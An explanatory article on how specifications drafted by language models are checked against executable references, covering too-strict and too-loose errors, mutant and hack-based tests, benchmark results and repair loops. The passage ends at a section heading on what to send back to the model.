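# Validating specifications drafted by language models, with and without an executable reference

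## What it means to check a specification against a working implementation

A specification defines which behaviour of a program or system is acceptable, precisely enough that a machine or a careful reader can apply it to a particular case. Large language models can now draft specifications, but the drafts are sometimes wrong. If a working implementation already exists, people can test a draft against it and use any disagreements to correct the draft.

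The specification for a single function is usually a contract with a precondition, which describes the inputs the function has to handle, and a postcondition, which constrains the output for those inputs. For a binary search, the precondition is that the list is sorted, and the postcondition is that the position it returns holds the item sought. A cloud service's answer to one request depends on the requests before it, so its specification needs a state model, which describes the states the service can be in and the actions that move it from one to another. A plain-language rule such as "never show one customer's orders to another" is also a specification, as long as a reader can apply it to a case and get an answer.

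Experts disagree about what counts as a specification. *Specification Engineering*, by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, reports on a September 2025 seminar where some participants reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour and others thought nearly any software artifact, including code, qualified. The participants gave up on a definition and agreed instead to discuss the properties of a given specification, such as how formal or readable it is.

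### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a program meets its specification. Validation here means checking that the specification matches the intent, which is what the person responsible wants, whether or not anyone has written it down. Course slides from UC Irvine, which draw on a 1984 article by the software engineer Barry Boehm, summarize these as "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?"

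A proof is the strongest kind of verification, because it covers every possible input, where a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. It does nothing for validation. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* (2025) has a two-line example in the programming language Haskell:

```
inc :: Int -> Int
inc x = x - 1
```

The first line is a specification: for any whole number, the function returns a whole number. The compiler checks this automatically, and it holds. The function is therefore provably correct, and it subtracts one where its name promises to add one. The proof has no flaw in it. Nobody put the property inc(x) > x into the specification, so nobody proved it. (Adding that property would catch this bug and still let through a function that adds two.)

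An even emptier specification is the postcondition "true", which every program satisfies. Language models produce something close to it quite often. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) collected 14,936 specifications of Java methods that had passed an automatic verifier, and 22.7% of them had no postcondition. Six language models wrote about 95% of the collection, and two older rule-based tools wrote the rest. The language models included the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all since surpassed by newer models.

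### Too strict and too loose

For a function, a behaviour is a pair: an input and the output that came back. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) accordingly defines a specification as a predicate on such pairs, true of the ones it accepts and false of the ones it rejects. Call the set of intended pairs I and the set of accepted pairs A. A perfect specification has A = I, and it can miss in two directions:

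- It is **too strict** if some intended behaviour falls outside A (I ⊄ A).
- It is **too loose** if A contains some behaviour that nobody intended (A ⊄ I).

A draft specification can both reject the right answer and accept a wrong one. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one reading keeps a single copy of each number and returns 1, 2, 3, 4. Another drops every number that repeats and returns 1, 3, 4. If the user meant the second, a draft based on the first rejects 1, 3, 4 and accepts 1, 2, 3, 4. Lahiri offers a postcondition for the second reading: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. This is still slightly too loose, because it doesn't limit how often a number may appear in the result and so accepts 1, 1,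 3, 4.

Misu and colleagues show a model-written contract for a method that swaps the case of a letter and leaves every other character unchanged. The postcondition requires only that a lowercase letter become some capital, so turning "b" into "Q" passes. The precondition excludes characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly, so it is too strict when judged on inputs. But the same defect makes the contract too loose when judged on input-output pairs, because a contract allows any output for an input outside its precondition. It is cleaner to judge the precondition on inputs and the postcondition on outputs, as Misu and colleagues do, since here the precondition needs to be weakened and the postcondition strengthened.

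Whether it is worse for a specification to be too strict or too loose depends on what it is for. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) considers the policy that all requests to a payment service must be authenticated. Suppose the owner means that both sides must present certificates. A draft that also demands a signed token is too strict, but a gateway can enforce it without letting a bad request in. A draft that accepts any valid credential is too loose to enforce, but a customer of the service can safely rely on it because every request that meets the intended policy carries a valid credential. If A is the set of requests the draft allows and I is the set the owner intends to allow, a rule to enforce needs A ⊆ I, and an assumption to rely on needs I ⊆ A.

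The literature mostly calls the two properties "soundness" and "completeness", but studies differ on which is which. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it does not reject correct behaviour and complete if it rejects incorrect behaviour, and *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) follows the same usage. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) swaps the two terms, and the "soundness" tests in *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) likewise look for incorrect behaviour that a draft accepts.

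### Why models draft specifications, and who can tell whether they are right

Few programmers have training in writing formal specifications, and for a long time they had little reason to learn, because proving that code met one took so much work. It now takes far less. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) reports that verifying one layer of one encryption algorithm at first took about six months. Specifying, implementing and verifying a whole additional algorithm now takes about a week of an AI agent's work and a few days of human review. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that wrote the internal specifications and proofs for a production library in 11.4 hours, for $466.99 in model fees, after people had supplied the top-level contracts and a trusted library.

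Now that proofs are this easy to produce, good specifications are scarcer than proofs. Metz reports in The New York Times that startups and the large AI labs are building systems to verify ordinary software, but somebody must first specify how the software should behave. In Ho and colleagues' project, the core specifications are 2,827 lines long, compared with about 16,700 lines of program code and 125,000 lines of proof. A machine checks the proofs, but people have to review and test the specifications, and if those are wrong the proofs are worth little.

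Recent models can also write the specification reasonably well. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), which used Claude Opus 4.5 among its models, 106 of 110 generated contracts were logically equivalent to an expert's. On one task, Opus 4.5 wrote a postcondition that was too weak in one attempt and too strong in another. The verifier passed both (a postcondition that is too strong can still be true of a particular program), but tests exposed the errors.

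People make these mistakes too. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) found non-trivial bugs, some of them years old, in the specifications of Amazon Web Services code that had already been verified.

An oracle is any source for judging whether a given behaviour is correct. Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in March 2026 that a specification has no oracle except the user. Developers can test a program against its specification, but the specification itself should match the user's intent, which exists only in the user's head. Writing that intent down for comparison produces a second specification with the same problem. According to Lahiri, this leaves only indirect evidence: example inputs and outputs, deliberately altered outputs, cross-checks between code and documentation, and a few well-chosen questions to the user.

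Careful reading has a poor record of catching incorrect specifications. Lahiri describes a GPT-4 specification for finding the common elements of two lists, which expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required only that everything in the result appear in both lists, without repeats, so an empty list satisfies it for any input. Models do no better as readers. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own incorrect specifications and passed 49 of them, though a concrete failing case existed for each one.

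### Kinds of executable reference

An executable reference is an oracle that one can run to see the correct behaviour on a given input. It stands in for the user, and how well it does so depends on what the user wants. If the job is to imitate an existing system, whatever that system does is correct by definition. For example, Bhatnagar, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *A Case for Learned Cloud Emulators*, want a model to generate a stand-in for a commercial cloud on which engineers can try out their management programs. The model turns the provider's documentation into a state model and then into an emulator, and a last step, described in the paper's slides, aligns the emulator with the real cloud. Ho and colleagues, by contrast, treat the published encryption standard as the source of truth, so a program that implements it is good evidence of correct behaviour but does not define it.

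| Executable reference | Cases it covers | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Existing program | Any input one can feed it | One output per input; a trace, if someone adds logging |
| Recorded input-output pairs | Only the recorded ones | An accept or reject label for each pair |
| Device, such as a processor | Any input the hardware takes | One output per input |
| Live service | Any request it permits, at a cost | A response to each request; a trace over a series of them |
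| Trusted handwritten specification | Every input, in principle | An accept or reject label for any pair |

A trace is a recorded sequence of a running system's actions and states. Checking a state model requires a trace because a single output doesn't show the order in which these occurred.

Ho and colleagues use three of these kinds in one project. They run their specifications on official test vectors, which are inputs published with the correct outputs. When they need to investigate a discrepancy, they compare the specifications with Rust programs. They also compare their models of special processor instructions with how those instructions behave on real chips.

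A program returns only one output per run, which limits what a check can catch. If the draft rejects that output, either the draft is too strict or the program is wrong. The run can't show that the draft is too loose, because a correct program never produces a wrong output for the draft to reject, so someone has to construct wrong outputs. A check can also miss excessive strictness when several outputs are acceptable. If a search may return any matching position, a draft that allows only the one the program returns will pass every time and still be too strict.

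A trusted specification avoids both limits, because a verifier can compare it with the draft by logic over all inputs. If Q is the draft's postcondition and Q₀ the trusted one, a proof that Q implies Q₀ shows that Q is not too loose, and a proof that Q₀ implies Q shows that it is not too strict. Wang and colleagues run this comparison in both directions, and do the same for preconditions. In one of their examples, a function should return a shortest list from a collection. The draft required a list of the minimum length but didn't require it to come from the collection, so for a collection holding the lists (1, 2) and (3) it accepted the list (9). A failed proof attempt, however, doesn't show that the implication is false, and it provides no counterexample. The trusted specification can also be wrong. Wang and colleagues flagged 61 of their 762 reference specifications as suspicious and,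 on review, labelled 36 of those as probably defective.

### The procedure in five steps

A real error in a specification of ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys, is small enough to check by hand. One step of ML-KEM expands a d-bit number x back to a larger scale by computing 3329·x / 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. In integer arithmetic, this rounding is done by adding half the divisor, 2^(d−1), before dividing. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports that the formal specification in a library by the company Cryspen instead added 1664, the right constant for the companion function, which divides by 3329. Symbolic Software is in an open quarrel with Cryspen, and its tone shows it, but anyone can redo the arithmetic. A person wrote this specification in 2024, but a model could have made the same mistake, and the procedure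 for catching it would be the same.

1. **Draft.** A model reads the requirements, the documentation or the code and writes a specification.
2. **Run.** Someone puts the draft into a form that a machine can evaluate on a concrete case, and gives the same case to the reference. With d = 1 and x = 0, Cryspen's specification yields 832. Its program code, which had the formula right, yields 0.
3. **Test.** One case is rarely enough, and the choice of cases matters. Symbolic Software writes that the specification is wrong on every input for five values of d, including 11. That overstates it: with d = 11, an input of 0 gives 0 under both formulas, and an input of 1 gives 2 under both. A tester who tried only those would have seen no problem.
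4. **Repair.** Each counterexample, a concrete case on which draft and oracle disagree, goes back to the model, which revises the draft. The right revision here replaces 1664 with 2^(d−1). A lazy one returns 0 whenever x is 0. That passes the test that failed and leaves x = 1 at 2496 where it should be 1665, so it is an overfitted repair.
5. **Settle disagreements.** A mismatch shows that the draft and the reference differ, and either could be at fault. In this case the text of the standard decides for the code. Had the code been wrong and the specification right, the same mismatch would have appeared, and anyone who trusted the code by default would have "repaired" a correct specification into a wrong one.

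According to Symbolic Software, the mismatch at Cryspen remained because the build settings made the proof checker accept the connecting proof without checking it. An attempt to complete the proof would have failed, and comparing the two formulas at d = 1 and x = 0 would have shown that they differ.

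## Running the draft on correct and incorrect behaviour

Cryspen's rounding formula was easy to check because it was already arithmetic. Most specifications state a condition, such as "no earlier position holds the item", instead of computing a result. Testing such a specification on a concrete case first requires a way to determine whether the case meets the condition.

### Getting a verdict on one case

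The method started with specifications that could run as they were. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, asked language models to turn the plain-language description of a function into a postcondition in the form of an ordinary Python or Java assertion. They ran a correct program on a set of test inputs and checked that the assertion held every time. Then they ran a set of incorrect programs on the same inputs. If C is the set of incorrect programs, T the set of inputs and Q the postcondition, the score of Q is the share of incorrect programs that it catches at least once:

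|{c ∈ C : Q(i, c(i)) is false for some i ∈ T}| / |C|

Without the second step, the postcondition "true" would get a perfect score. GPT-4 wrote a correct postcondition for up to 96% of the Python problems, and the correct ones caught up to 81% of the incorrect programs on average. In a separate test on large Java projects, the models' assertions caught 64 historical bugs. Doing better on one step can mean doing worse on the other. In one problem, the function must replace spaces with underscores, and any run of more than two spaces with a hyphen. A GPT-4 assertion meant to cover the whole task was wrong. Another, which required only that no spaces remain, was correct, but a function that always returned an empty string would satisfy it.

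Languages built for verification also allow conditions that no program can evaluate directly, such as one about every whole number. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, therefore put the question to a solver, a program that searches for proofs of logical formulas. The specifications were in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. For each test, Lahiri's tool throws away the body of the method and puts two assignments in its place, one fixing the input at i and one fixing the output at o. It then asks Dafny to prove that the postcondition holds:

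{true} x := i; y := o {Q(x, y)}

If the proof succeeds, the draft accepts the pair. To find out whether the draft rejects a wrong output o′, the tool replaces o with o′ and checks whether the proof fails.

The weak point is that a proof can also fail because the solver stopped without an answer. Lahiri's tool therefore tries wrong outputs only after Dafny has proved the correct ones. The two claims differ in a single value, so Lahiri conjectures that a solver that proved the first would probably prove the second if it were true. Correct outputs can also be hard to prove. To confirm that 97 is prime, the solver has to consider every number up to 96, and with a recursive definition it has to unroll the definition once for each element of the array in the test. The prototype handled 64 of 153 specifications, though crude parsing accounted for many of the rest.

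*Verus-SpecGym* gets around the failed-proof problem by asking two questions and keeping a second method in reserve. Its specifications are for Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust. Verus has a feature called exec_spec, which compiles a specification into a Rust function that returns true or false. Each quantifier becomes a loop. The condition "for every i from 0 up to n, arr[i] is not k" turns into something like this:

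```
let mut ok = true;
let mut i = 0;
while i < n {
    if arr[i] == k { ok = false; break; }
    i += 1;
}
```

This works only if the variable has a lower and an upper limit and the machine can step through the values in between, so a condition on all whole numbers won't compile. The benchmark uses an extended version of exec_spec that also handles several variables at once, as well as sets, maps and other collections. This version skips the step in which Verus proves that the compiled code matches the specification, because that proof can fail even when the code is good enough for a test. As a result, an arithmetic overflow or an endless loop shows up only when the code runs.

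For each test, the evaluator then goes through the following steps:

1. It asks Verus to prove that the draft accepts the case. If that succeeds, the verdict is "accept".
2. It asks Verus to prove that the draft rejects the case. If that succeeds, the verdict is "reject".
3. If Verus can prove neither, the evaluator compiles the draft, runs it on the case and takes the answer.
4. If the run crashes, takes too long or exhausts the memory, the case stays undecided.

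A rejection now needs either its own proof or an actual run. The solver settles many preconditions by itself, but for postconditions the better models' drafts often needed the run. A draft passes only if it gets the right verdict on every test, so it fails if any case is undecided or if it doesn't compile. This makes the scores harder to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex failed 245 tasks, 54 of them because the draft didn't compile, and nobody knows whether those drafts had the right meaning.

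A verifier's "unknown" result can also deserve its own category. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (Le-Cong, Le and Murray, 2025) introduces FormalBench, a benchmark in which a verifier tries to prove that a Java program meets the model's specification. Earlier studies had counted inconclusive results as failures. Le-Cong and colleagues found that most inconclusive results came from specifications with too little detail for the verifier to reach a conclusion, and that these specifications were generally better than the ones the verifier refuted.

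Using a solver takes far more resources in Lean, a proof assistant with a much richer logic than Dafny's. The blog post *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (Feng, 2026) reports that a budget that covers dozens of test cases in Dafny covers three or four in Lean. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes the same research group's tool, LeetProof, which mostly does without proofs at this stage. LeetProof instead uses property-based testing, which automatically generates many values and searches for one that violates a stated property.

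Such a search works well for "for every" conditions, because a single violation refutes them. A "there exists" condition is harder, since refuting it means ruling out every candidate. For example, to test the condition that some position in an array holds a negative number, LeetProof looks for an inequality that limits the position, here that it is smaller than the array's length. It then has Lean prove that the limit holds and tries each position in turn. If it can't find a limit, it can't test the condition this way.

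### Four groups of tests

A contract has a precondition and a postcondition, and each can be too strict or too loose. *Verus-SpecGym* has a group of tests for each of these four kinds of error. In its example, the program must search a sorted array of n numbers for a number k and return the leftmost position of k, counting from 0, or −1 if k is absent.

| Group | Test | Right verdict | Faulty draft | Result |
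|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | Accept | Precondition: each number is larger than the one before | Rejects the repeated 20s (too strict) |
| Invalid inputs | [3, 2, 3], k = 2 | Reject | Precondition: the array has n numbers | Accepts an unsorted array (too loose) |
| Correct outputs | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 24, output −1 | Accept | Postcondition: allows only positions where k was found | Rejects −1 (too strict) |
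| Wrong outputs | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20, output 3 | Reject | Postcondition: −1 if k is absent, otherwise any position that holds k | Accepts 3, though the leftmost 20 is at 1 (too loose) |

The invalid input has to be a different array because the main one is sorted. The tests of outputs use valid inputs only.

The last draft's compiled check returns true for the incorrect output 3, because 3 isn't −1, it lies between 0 and 4, and the array holds 20 at that position. The draft is missing the condition that no position before the output holds k. With that condition added, the check loops over the earlier positions and rejects 3 because position 1 holds 20. It accepts the output 1 because the only earlier position, 0, holds 10. Tests with correct outputs could not have exposed this error, because the faulty draft accepts all of them.

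Somebody would probably notice the loose precondition, because a binary search doesn't work on unsorted arrays and would fail verification. The loose postcondition, however, would let a program that returns any matching position pass. Loose preconditions still cause trouble on harder tasks. In one such task, the input is a list of n rectangles, at least n − 1 of which are guaranteed to share a point. GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro both left out this guarantee, and without it nobody could prove a correct program correct.

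### Where the wrong behaviour comes from

Which errors a test can expose depends a good deal on where its wrong outputs come from.

One source of incorrect behaviour is mutants, which are correct programs or outputs that someone has deliberately made wrong. The easiest way to break a program is to apply a rule, such as changing a comparison or deleting a call. Endres and colleagues objected that such a program differs from the original in only one or two places, while human mistakes often involve a different approach altogether. They instead had language models write whole solutions from the task description, and kept those that failed at least one test and behaved differently from one another.

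*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) creates an average of about 24 mutants per method, some by rule-based edits and others by having GPT-4o mini rewrite a single line. The two kinds expose different weaknesses. GPT-5's postconditions rejected every mutant in 25.5% of attempts. The rate would have been 27.7% with only the model-written mutants and 30.9% with only the rule-based ones.

A mutant may also behave exactly like the original, in which case a perfect specification will accept it and get a lower score. Le-Cong and colleagues filtered such mutants out automatically, then inspected 232 of the rest and found three that still behaved like the original. They also compared mutant scores with human judgement on 20 specifications. The eight that annotators considered complete rejected 91% of their mutants on average, and the other twelve rejected 77%. Scores in the second group varied widely,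 so the score is better for comparing models than for approving an individual draft.

Altering outputs is simpler because it doesn't need a program. Lahiri's tool flips true to false, adds to or subtracts from a number, or drops or inserts an item in a list, and makes up to five changes per test. These changes were enough to show that the GPT-4 specification for the common elements of two lists, which reviewers had labelled "strong", was too weak. For a test whose answer is [4, 5], it also accepted [4] and [5]. LeetProof alters outputs in much the same way and at any depth, so it can change a single number in a list of lists.

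Small changes work because wrong outputs tend to resemble right ones. Feng's example is a function that writes a number in binary between two copies of "db", so that 32 becomes "db100000db". A published specification for it accepts "db/db" as well as "db0db" for the number 0. The specification turns each character into a digit by subtracting the character code of "0". The code of "/" is one lower, but Lean rounds negative results up to 0 for natural numbers, so "/" counts as a zero. A random string would almost never begin and end with "db", but changing one character of the right answer finds the error at once. Plain random search is sometimes enough. A draft for sorting a list allowed extra numbers in the result, and the search soon found that it accepted [0] for an empty list.

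*Verus-SpecGym* takes its tasks and its examples of wrong behaviour from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors can attack a rival's solution after it has passed the official tests. An attack, which the site calls a hack, is an input meant to break the solution. If the site rules the input invalid, it joins the invalid inputs. Otherwise it joins the valid inputs, and the site's ruling decides whether the attacked program's output joins the correct or the wrong outputs. The wrong outputs therefore come from programs that people wrote in an earnest attempt to solve the task.

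One wrong answer from an attacked program exposed an error in a draft that small alterations to a correct answer would have missed. The task is to pair all the whole numbers in a range so that no pair has a common factor above 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's draft required only that the two numbers in a pair not both be even. For the range 3 to 6, it therefore accepted the program's answer of (4, 5) and (3, 6), although 3 divides both 3 and 6. The only correct pairing is (3, 4) and (5, 6). Changing any one of those numbers either repeats a number or leaves the range, and the draft rejects both. Producing the wrong answer from the correct one requires changing two numbers together, by swapping the 4 and the 6.

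Hacks also supply invalid inputs, which mutants and altered outputs don't. In another task, the program picks four sticks that form a rectangle, and the task promises that this is always possible. A hack in which every stick has a different length breaks the promise, so a good precondition should reject it. (The benchmark leaves out inputs that are merely malformed, such as a word where a number belongs, because they would fail before reaching the specification.)

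Most software projects don't have many rivals attacking them, but they do have a history of bugs. Zhang and Zhai considered using those bugs, but a project usually has only one broken version for each fix, which is too few to measure how tightly a specification constrains a method.

### When several outputs are correct

LeetProof makes three checks on each test case, which consists of an input i and its expected output o. The precondition must accept i, and the postcondition must accept o for that input. The third check is for uniqueness, meaning that the postcondition must reject everything else:

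for every o′ ≠ o, Q(i, o′) is false

The tool tests whether the draft accepts only the expected output by searching for another that the draft accepts. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, a function should report whether an array is a rotated version of a sorted array. The draft stated that if the function returns true, the array has this property. It put no condition on returning false, so a function that always returned false would have satisfied it. Changing the expected output from "true" to "false" exposed the error immediately.

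The uniqueness check assumes that every input has exactly one correct output. Suppose the search function may return any matching position. For [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] and k = 20, a good draft would then accept 1, 2 and 3. If a test case lists 1 as the expected output, the check would find that the draft also accepts 2, and the tool would report a correct draft as too loose. Changing the draft to pass the check would make it too strict. LeetProof did produce two specifications that were too strict in this way, for instance by adding a tie-breaking rule that the task hadn't asked for. Feng and colleagues attribute this to a preference for specifications that allow one answer.

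Lahiri considered a uniqueness check in 2024 and decided against it for two reasons. Some tasks have more than one correct output. For example, a function that finds the common elements of two lists can return either [4, 5] or [5, 4]. The check is also all or nothing, so it gives a nearly exact specification the same mark as an empty one.

Feng suggests asking instead whether any two accepted outputs are equivalent, where the user defines what counts as equivalent. For the common elements, two lists could count as equivalent if they hold the same numbers in any order. But that definition is another small specification that somebody could get wrong. Codeforces uses a checker program, which somebody has to write for each problem, to decide whether an output is acceptable. An output that the checker rejects is therefore wrong, even if the problem has thousands of right answers.

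### How well models' drafts do

*Verus-SpecGym* has 581 tasks, with an average of 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 correct outputs and 55 wrong outputs per task. The models worked as agents that could read the documentation, run Verus and revise their drafts, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per task. They also had three sample tests, all cases that the draft should accept. The table shows the share of tasks on which a model's draft passed every test, and the share on which it accepted all the valid inputs and correct outputs.

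| Model | All four groups | Valid inputs and correct outputs only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 57.8% | 76.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1% | 58.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 29.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.3% | 31.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.5% | 24.8% |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since. Compilation errors accounted for much of the shortfall of the three lowest-scoring models, so their scores reflect unfamiliarity with Verus as well as misunderstood tasks.

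Testing on incorrect behaviour accounts for the gap between the columns. Of the GPT-5.3-Codex drafts that accepted all the correct behaviour, about a quarter also accepted some incorrect behaviour. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was about one in eighteen. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 90% on the easiest problems to 50% on the hardest. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote wrong specifications even for some problems it could solve. Among the tasks where its specification was wrong, 187 had a single correct output for every input and a Python solution by the same model to compare, and 153 of those solutions were correct.

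GPT-5.3-Codex was also inconsistent in which tasks it solved. Its three full runs scored 57.8%, 55.9% and 56.6%, but it solved 75.6% of the tasks at least once and only 34.8% all three times. Drafting several times and keeping the best version would therefore help a good deal, if the tests are good enough to identify the best version.

How many tests is enough? If a draft passes P of the T tests in a group, then k tests drawn at random will include at least one failure with probability

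1 − C(P, k) / C(T, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. A draft that passes 76 of 80 tests has a 42% chance of being caught by 10 of them and a 98% chance of being caught by 50. The team behind *Verus-SpecGym* used this formula to work out what the scores would have been with fewer tests. With none, every draft passes. The scores drop steeply over the first few tests and are nearly flat after 25 to 50 per group, though for some models the tests with correct outputs kept finding new failures up to about 75. The flat stretch means that more tests of the same kind would add little. It doesn't rule out errors that this kind of test never touches.

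Judging drafts with a language model is cheaper than running a set of tests, but less accurate. GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own drafts, given the problem statement and a few tests. It approved 49 of the drafts that failed the full tests, or 26% of them, and rejected 26 of the 336 that passed every test. About one in seven of the 359 drafts it approved was wrong. The comparison favours the tests, because they define what counts as a failure. Some of the 26 rejected drafts may have had real errors that the tests missed.

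Contest problems are short and self-contained, whereas Zhang and Zhai's benchmark, PostcondBench, uses 420 Python and Java methods from 121 real projects. A set of postconditions counts as correct if it holds throughout the project's own tests, and as complete if it also rejects every mutant. GPT-5 produced a correct set in 48.3% of attempts and a complete one in 25.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a correct set more often, in 62.9% of attempts, but a complete one in only 20.7%. The three open models, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, each produced a complete set in less than 10% of attempts. Newer models have since overtaken all five. A short guide to the specification languages raised Claude's correct share to 81.4%, but its complete share only to 28.3%, so unfamiliar syntax explains much of why postconditions rejected correct behaviour but little of why they accepted mutants.

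Zhang and Zhai examined 50 cases in which correct postconditions from GPT-5 or Claude failed to catch a mutant. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the method's return value too loosely, and that value was often a plain number. For a function that computes the distance between two points, Claude's postconditions required a non-negative decimal number that is zero exactly when the points coincide. A mutant that starts its sum of squares at 1 instead of 0 meets these requirements for any two different points.

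FormalBench is a harder test, run on older models. It has 700 Java programs, and a specification succeeds only if the verifier can prove that the program meets it for every input. With no examples in the prompt, the better models succeeded about 10% of the time. The best result was 16.6%, from DeepSeek-V3 with worked examples and step-by-step guidance, and its specifications rejected 89.6% of the mutants. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o reached 15.4% and 15.0% with the same help. These success rates are limited evidence about validation, because a model also had to annotate the program's loops so that the proof would go through, and many failures were syntax errors.

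The results were also fragile. Le-Cong and colleagues took programs the models had previously handled and rewrote them without changing what they do, for example by renaming variables. The models failed on 27% to 39% of these variants.

### Errors in published specifications

Specifications written by people fail these tests too. In the blog post, Feng describes a trial of property-based testing on VERINA and CLEVER, two published benchmarks for verified programming in Lean whose specifications serve as the reference answers. The tests flagged 13 of 188 specifications in VERINA and 18 of 104 in CLEVER as too loose, or about 10% overall. The paper by Feng and colleagues classifies two of the CLEVER cases differently, one as a bug in the reference program and the other as possibly wrong in some other way, but the overall share hardly changes. The maintainers of both benchmarks have acknowledged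 nearly all of the reports.

One VERINA task is like the search example but asks for the last position of a number in a sorted array, or −1 if the number is absent. The specification had a condition for outputs of 0 or more and another for −1, but none for −2, so it accepted −2 for any input. It also accepted 0 as the position of the number 0 in an empty array, because Lean returns a default value when a program reads past the end of an array, and the default for whole numbers is 0. Requiring the output to be at least −1 and less than the array's length fixes both errors.

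Property-based testing was also fast, finding the 13 problems in VERINA in nine minutes. Trying to prove that newly drafted specifications were equivalent to the published ones took about eight hours and brought the number of known problems to 16.

LeetProof, running on GPT-5.2, wrote those new drafts. Lean proofs showed that 150 of the 188 were equivalent to the reference. Feng and colleagues reviewed the others by hand and concluded that 33 more were correct or at least defensible, including the 16 where they found the reference at fault. The remaining five were errors: the two with unrequested restrictions and three that were simply wrong.

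The tests caught only two of the seven faulty drafts that got past a language-model judge, which reviewed each draft first. The three wrong specifications that remained were all too strict in rare cases. LeetProof has the same model write the draft and about ten test cases for it, and for these three, none of the test cases was one that the draft wrongly rejected.

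## Repairing the draft from its failed tests

When a draft fails a test, a repair loop automatically shows the model the failed case and asks for a correction, repeating until the draft passes or the budget runs out. Such loops can raise scores a great deal, but they can also introduce errors into drafts that were already right, or end with a draft that passes every test and is still wrong.

### The loop and its choices

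Published systems differ, but most are some version of this:

```
write a draft
repeat for at most N rounds:
    check syntax and types
    run all tests collected so far
    if everything passes:
        write new tests that try to break this draft
        if it passes those too, accept it and stop
        add the new tests to the collection
    send the errors or counterexamples to the model
    get a revised draft
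    if the revision is worse, discard it and keep the old one
report failure, with the tests that still fail
```

A model can write the draft whole or in pieces. *Expecto* (Lee and Heo, 2026) has the model write the top level first and describe the missing parts in plain language, to fill in later. One task is to decide whether a single bomb, which clears one row and one column, can destroy every wall in a grid. The top level says that if the answer is yes, the bomb's position must be valid and must reach all the walls. Suppose the model then defines a valid position in an n × m grid as 0 ≤ x < n and 0 ≤ y < m. The task counts from 1, so this definition rules out the task's example of a 1 × 1 grid with a bomb at (1, 1). A solver can detect the conflict before the model has defined "reaches all the walls", since no definition of it would make the example acceptable. The model gets up to three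 chances to repair the piece, and the tool drops it if they all fail. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, the tool produced 1.2 to 2.8 times as many correct specifications for programming problems as methods that ask for the whole specification at once.

Syntax and type checks come first because they take little compute and nobody can test a draft that doesn't compile. When tests fail, the loop can return one counterexample or many to the model. *SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), whose tool writes specifications for existing C programs, returns one. The tool picks a mutant that the draft failed to reject, then prompts the model to explain how it differs from the real program and to write a clause that captures the difference. A single case keeps the request focused, but with several related cases, a fix that covers only one of them is less likely to pass.

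The model can then revise the faulty part, rewrite everything or start again from the requirements. Revising only the faulty part protects what already works, so SpecSyn keeps every clause that the verifier has accepted and requests replacements only for the others. Starting again helps if the model makes different mistakes each time, as GPT-5.3-Codex did in *Verus-SpecGym*, but models often repeat their mistakes. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) had models turn word problems in logic, constraint solving and planning into specifications for a solver. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing three drafts and selecting one raised accuracy on the logic problems only from 78.6% to 80.0%, and a perfect selector would have reached 81.3%. On one set of 500 problems, Sonnet's three drafts disagreed on only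 7.

Another option is to bring in a second model. *AutoReSpec* (Ayon and Ahmed, 2026) starts with a small, cheap model. If that model runs out of rounds, a stronger one gets its last draft and the verifier's error. The rest of the conversation is left out because it might lead the stronger model into the same mistakes. The pairs came from Llama 3, Gemma 3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all long since overtaken by newer models. The system found a specification that verified for 67 of 72 Java programs, against 58 for an earlier tool, SpecGen. It also called the verifier more often, 12.4 times per program against 8.2, so some of the gain may come from making more attempts.

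### What to send back

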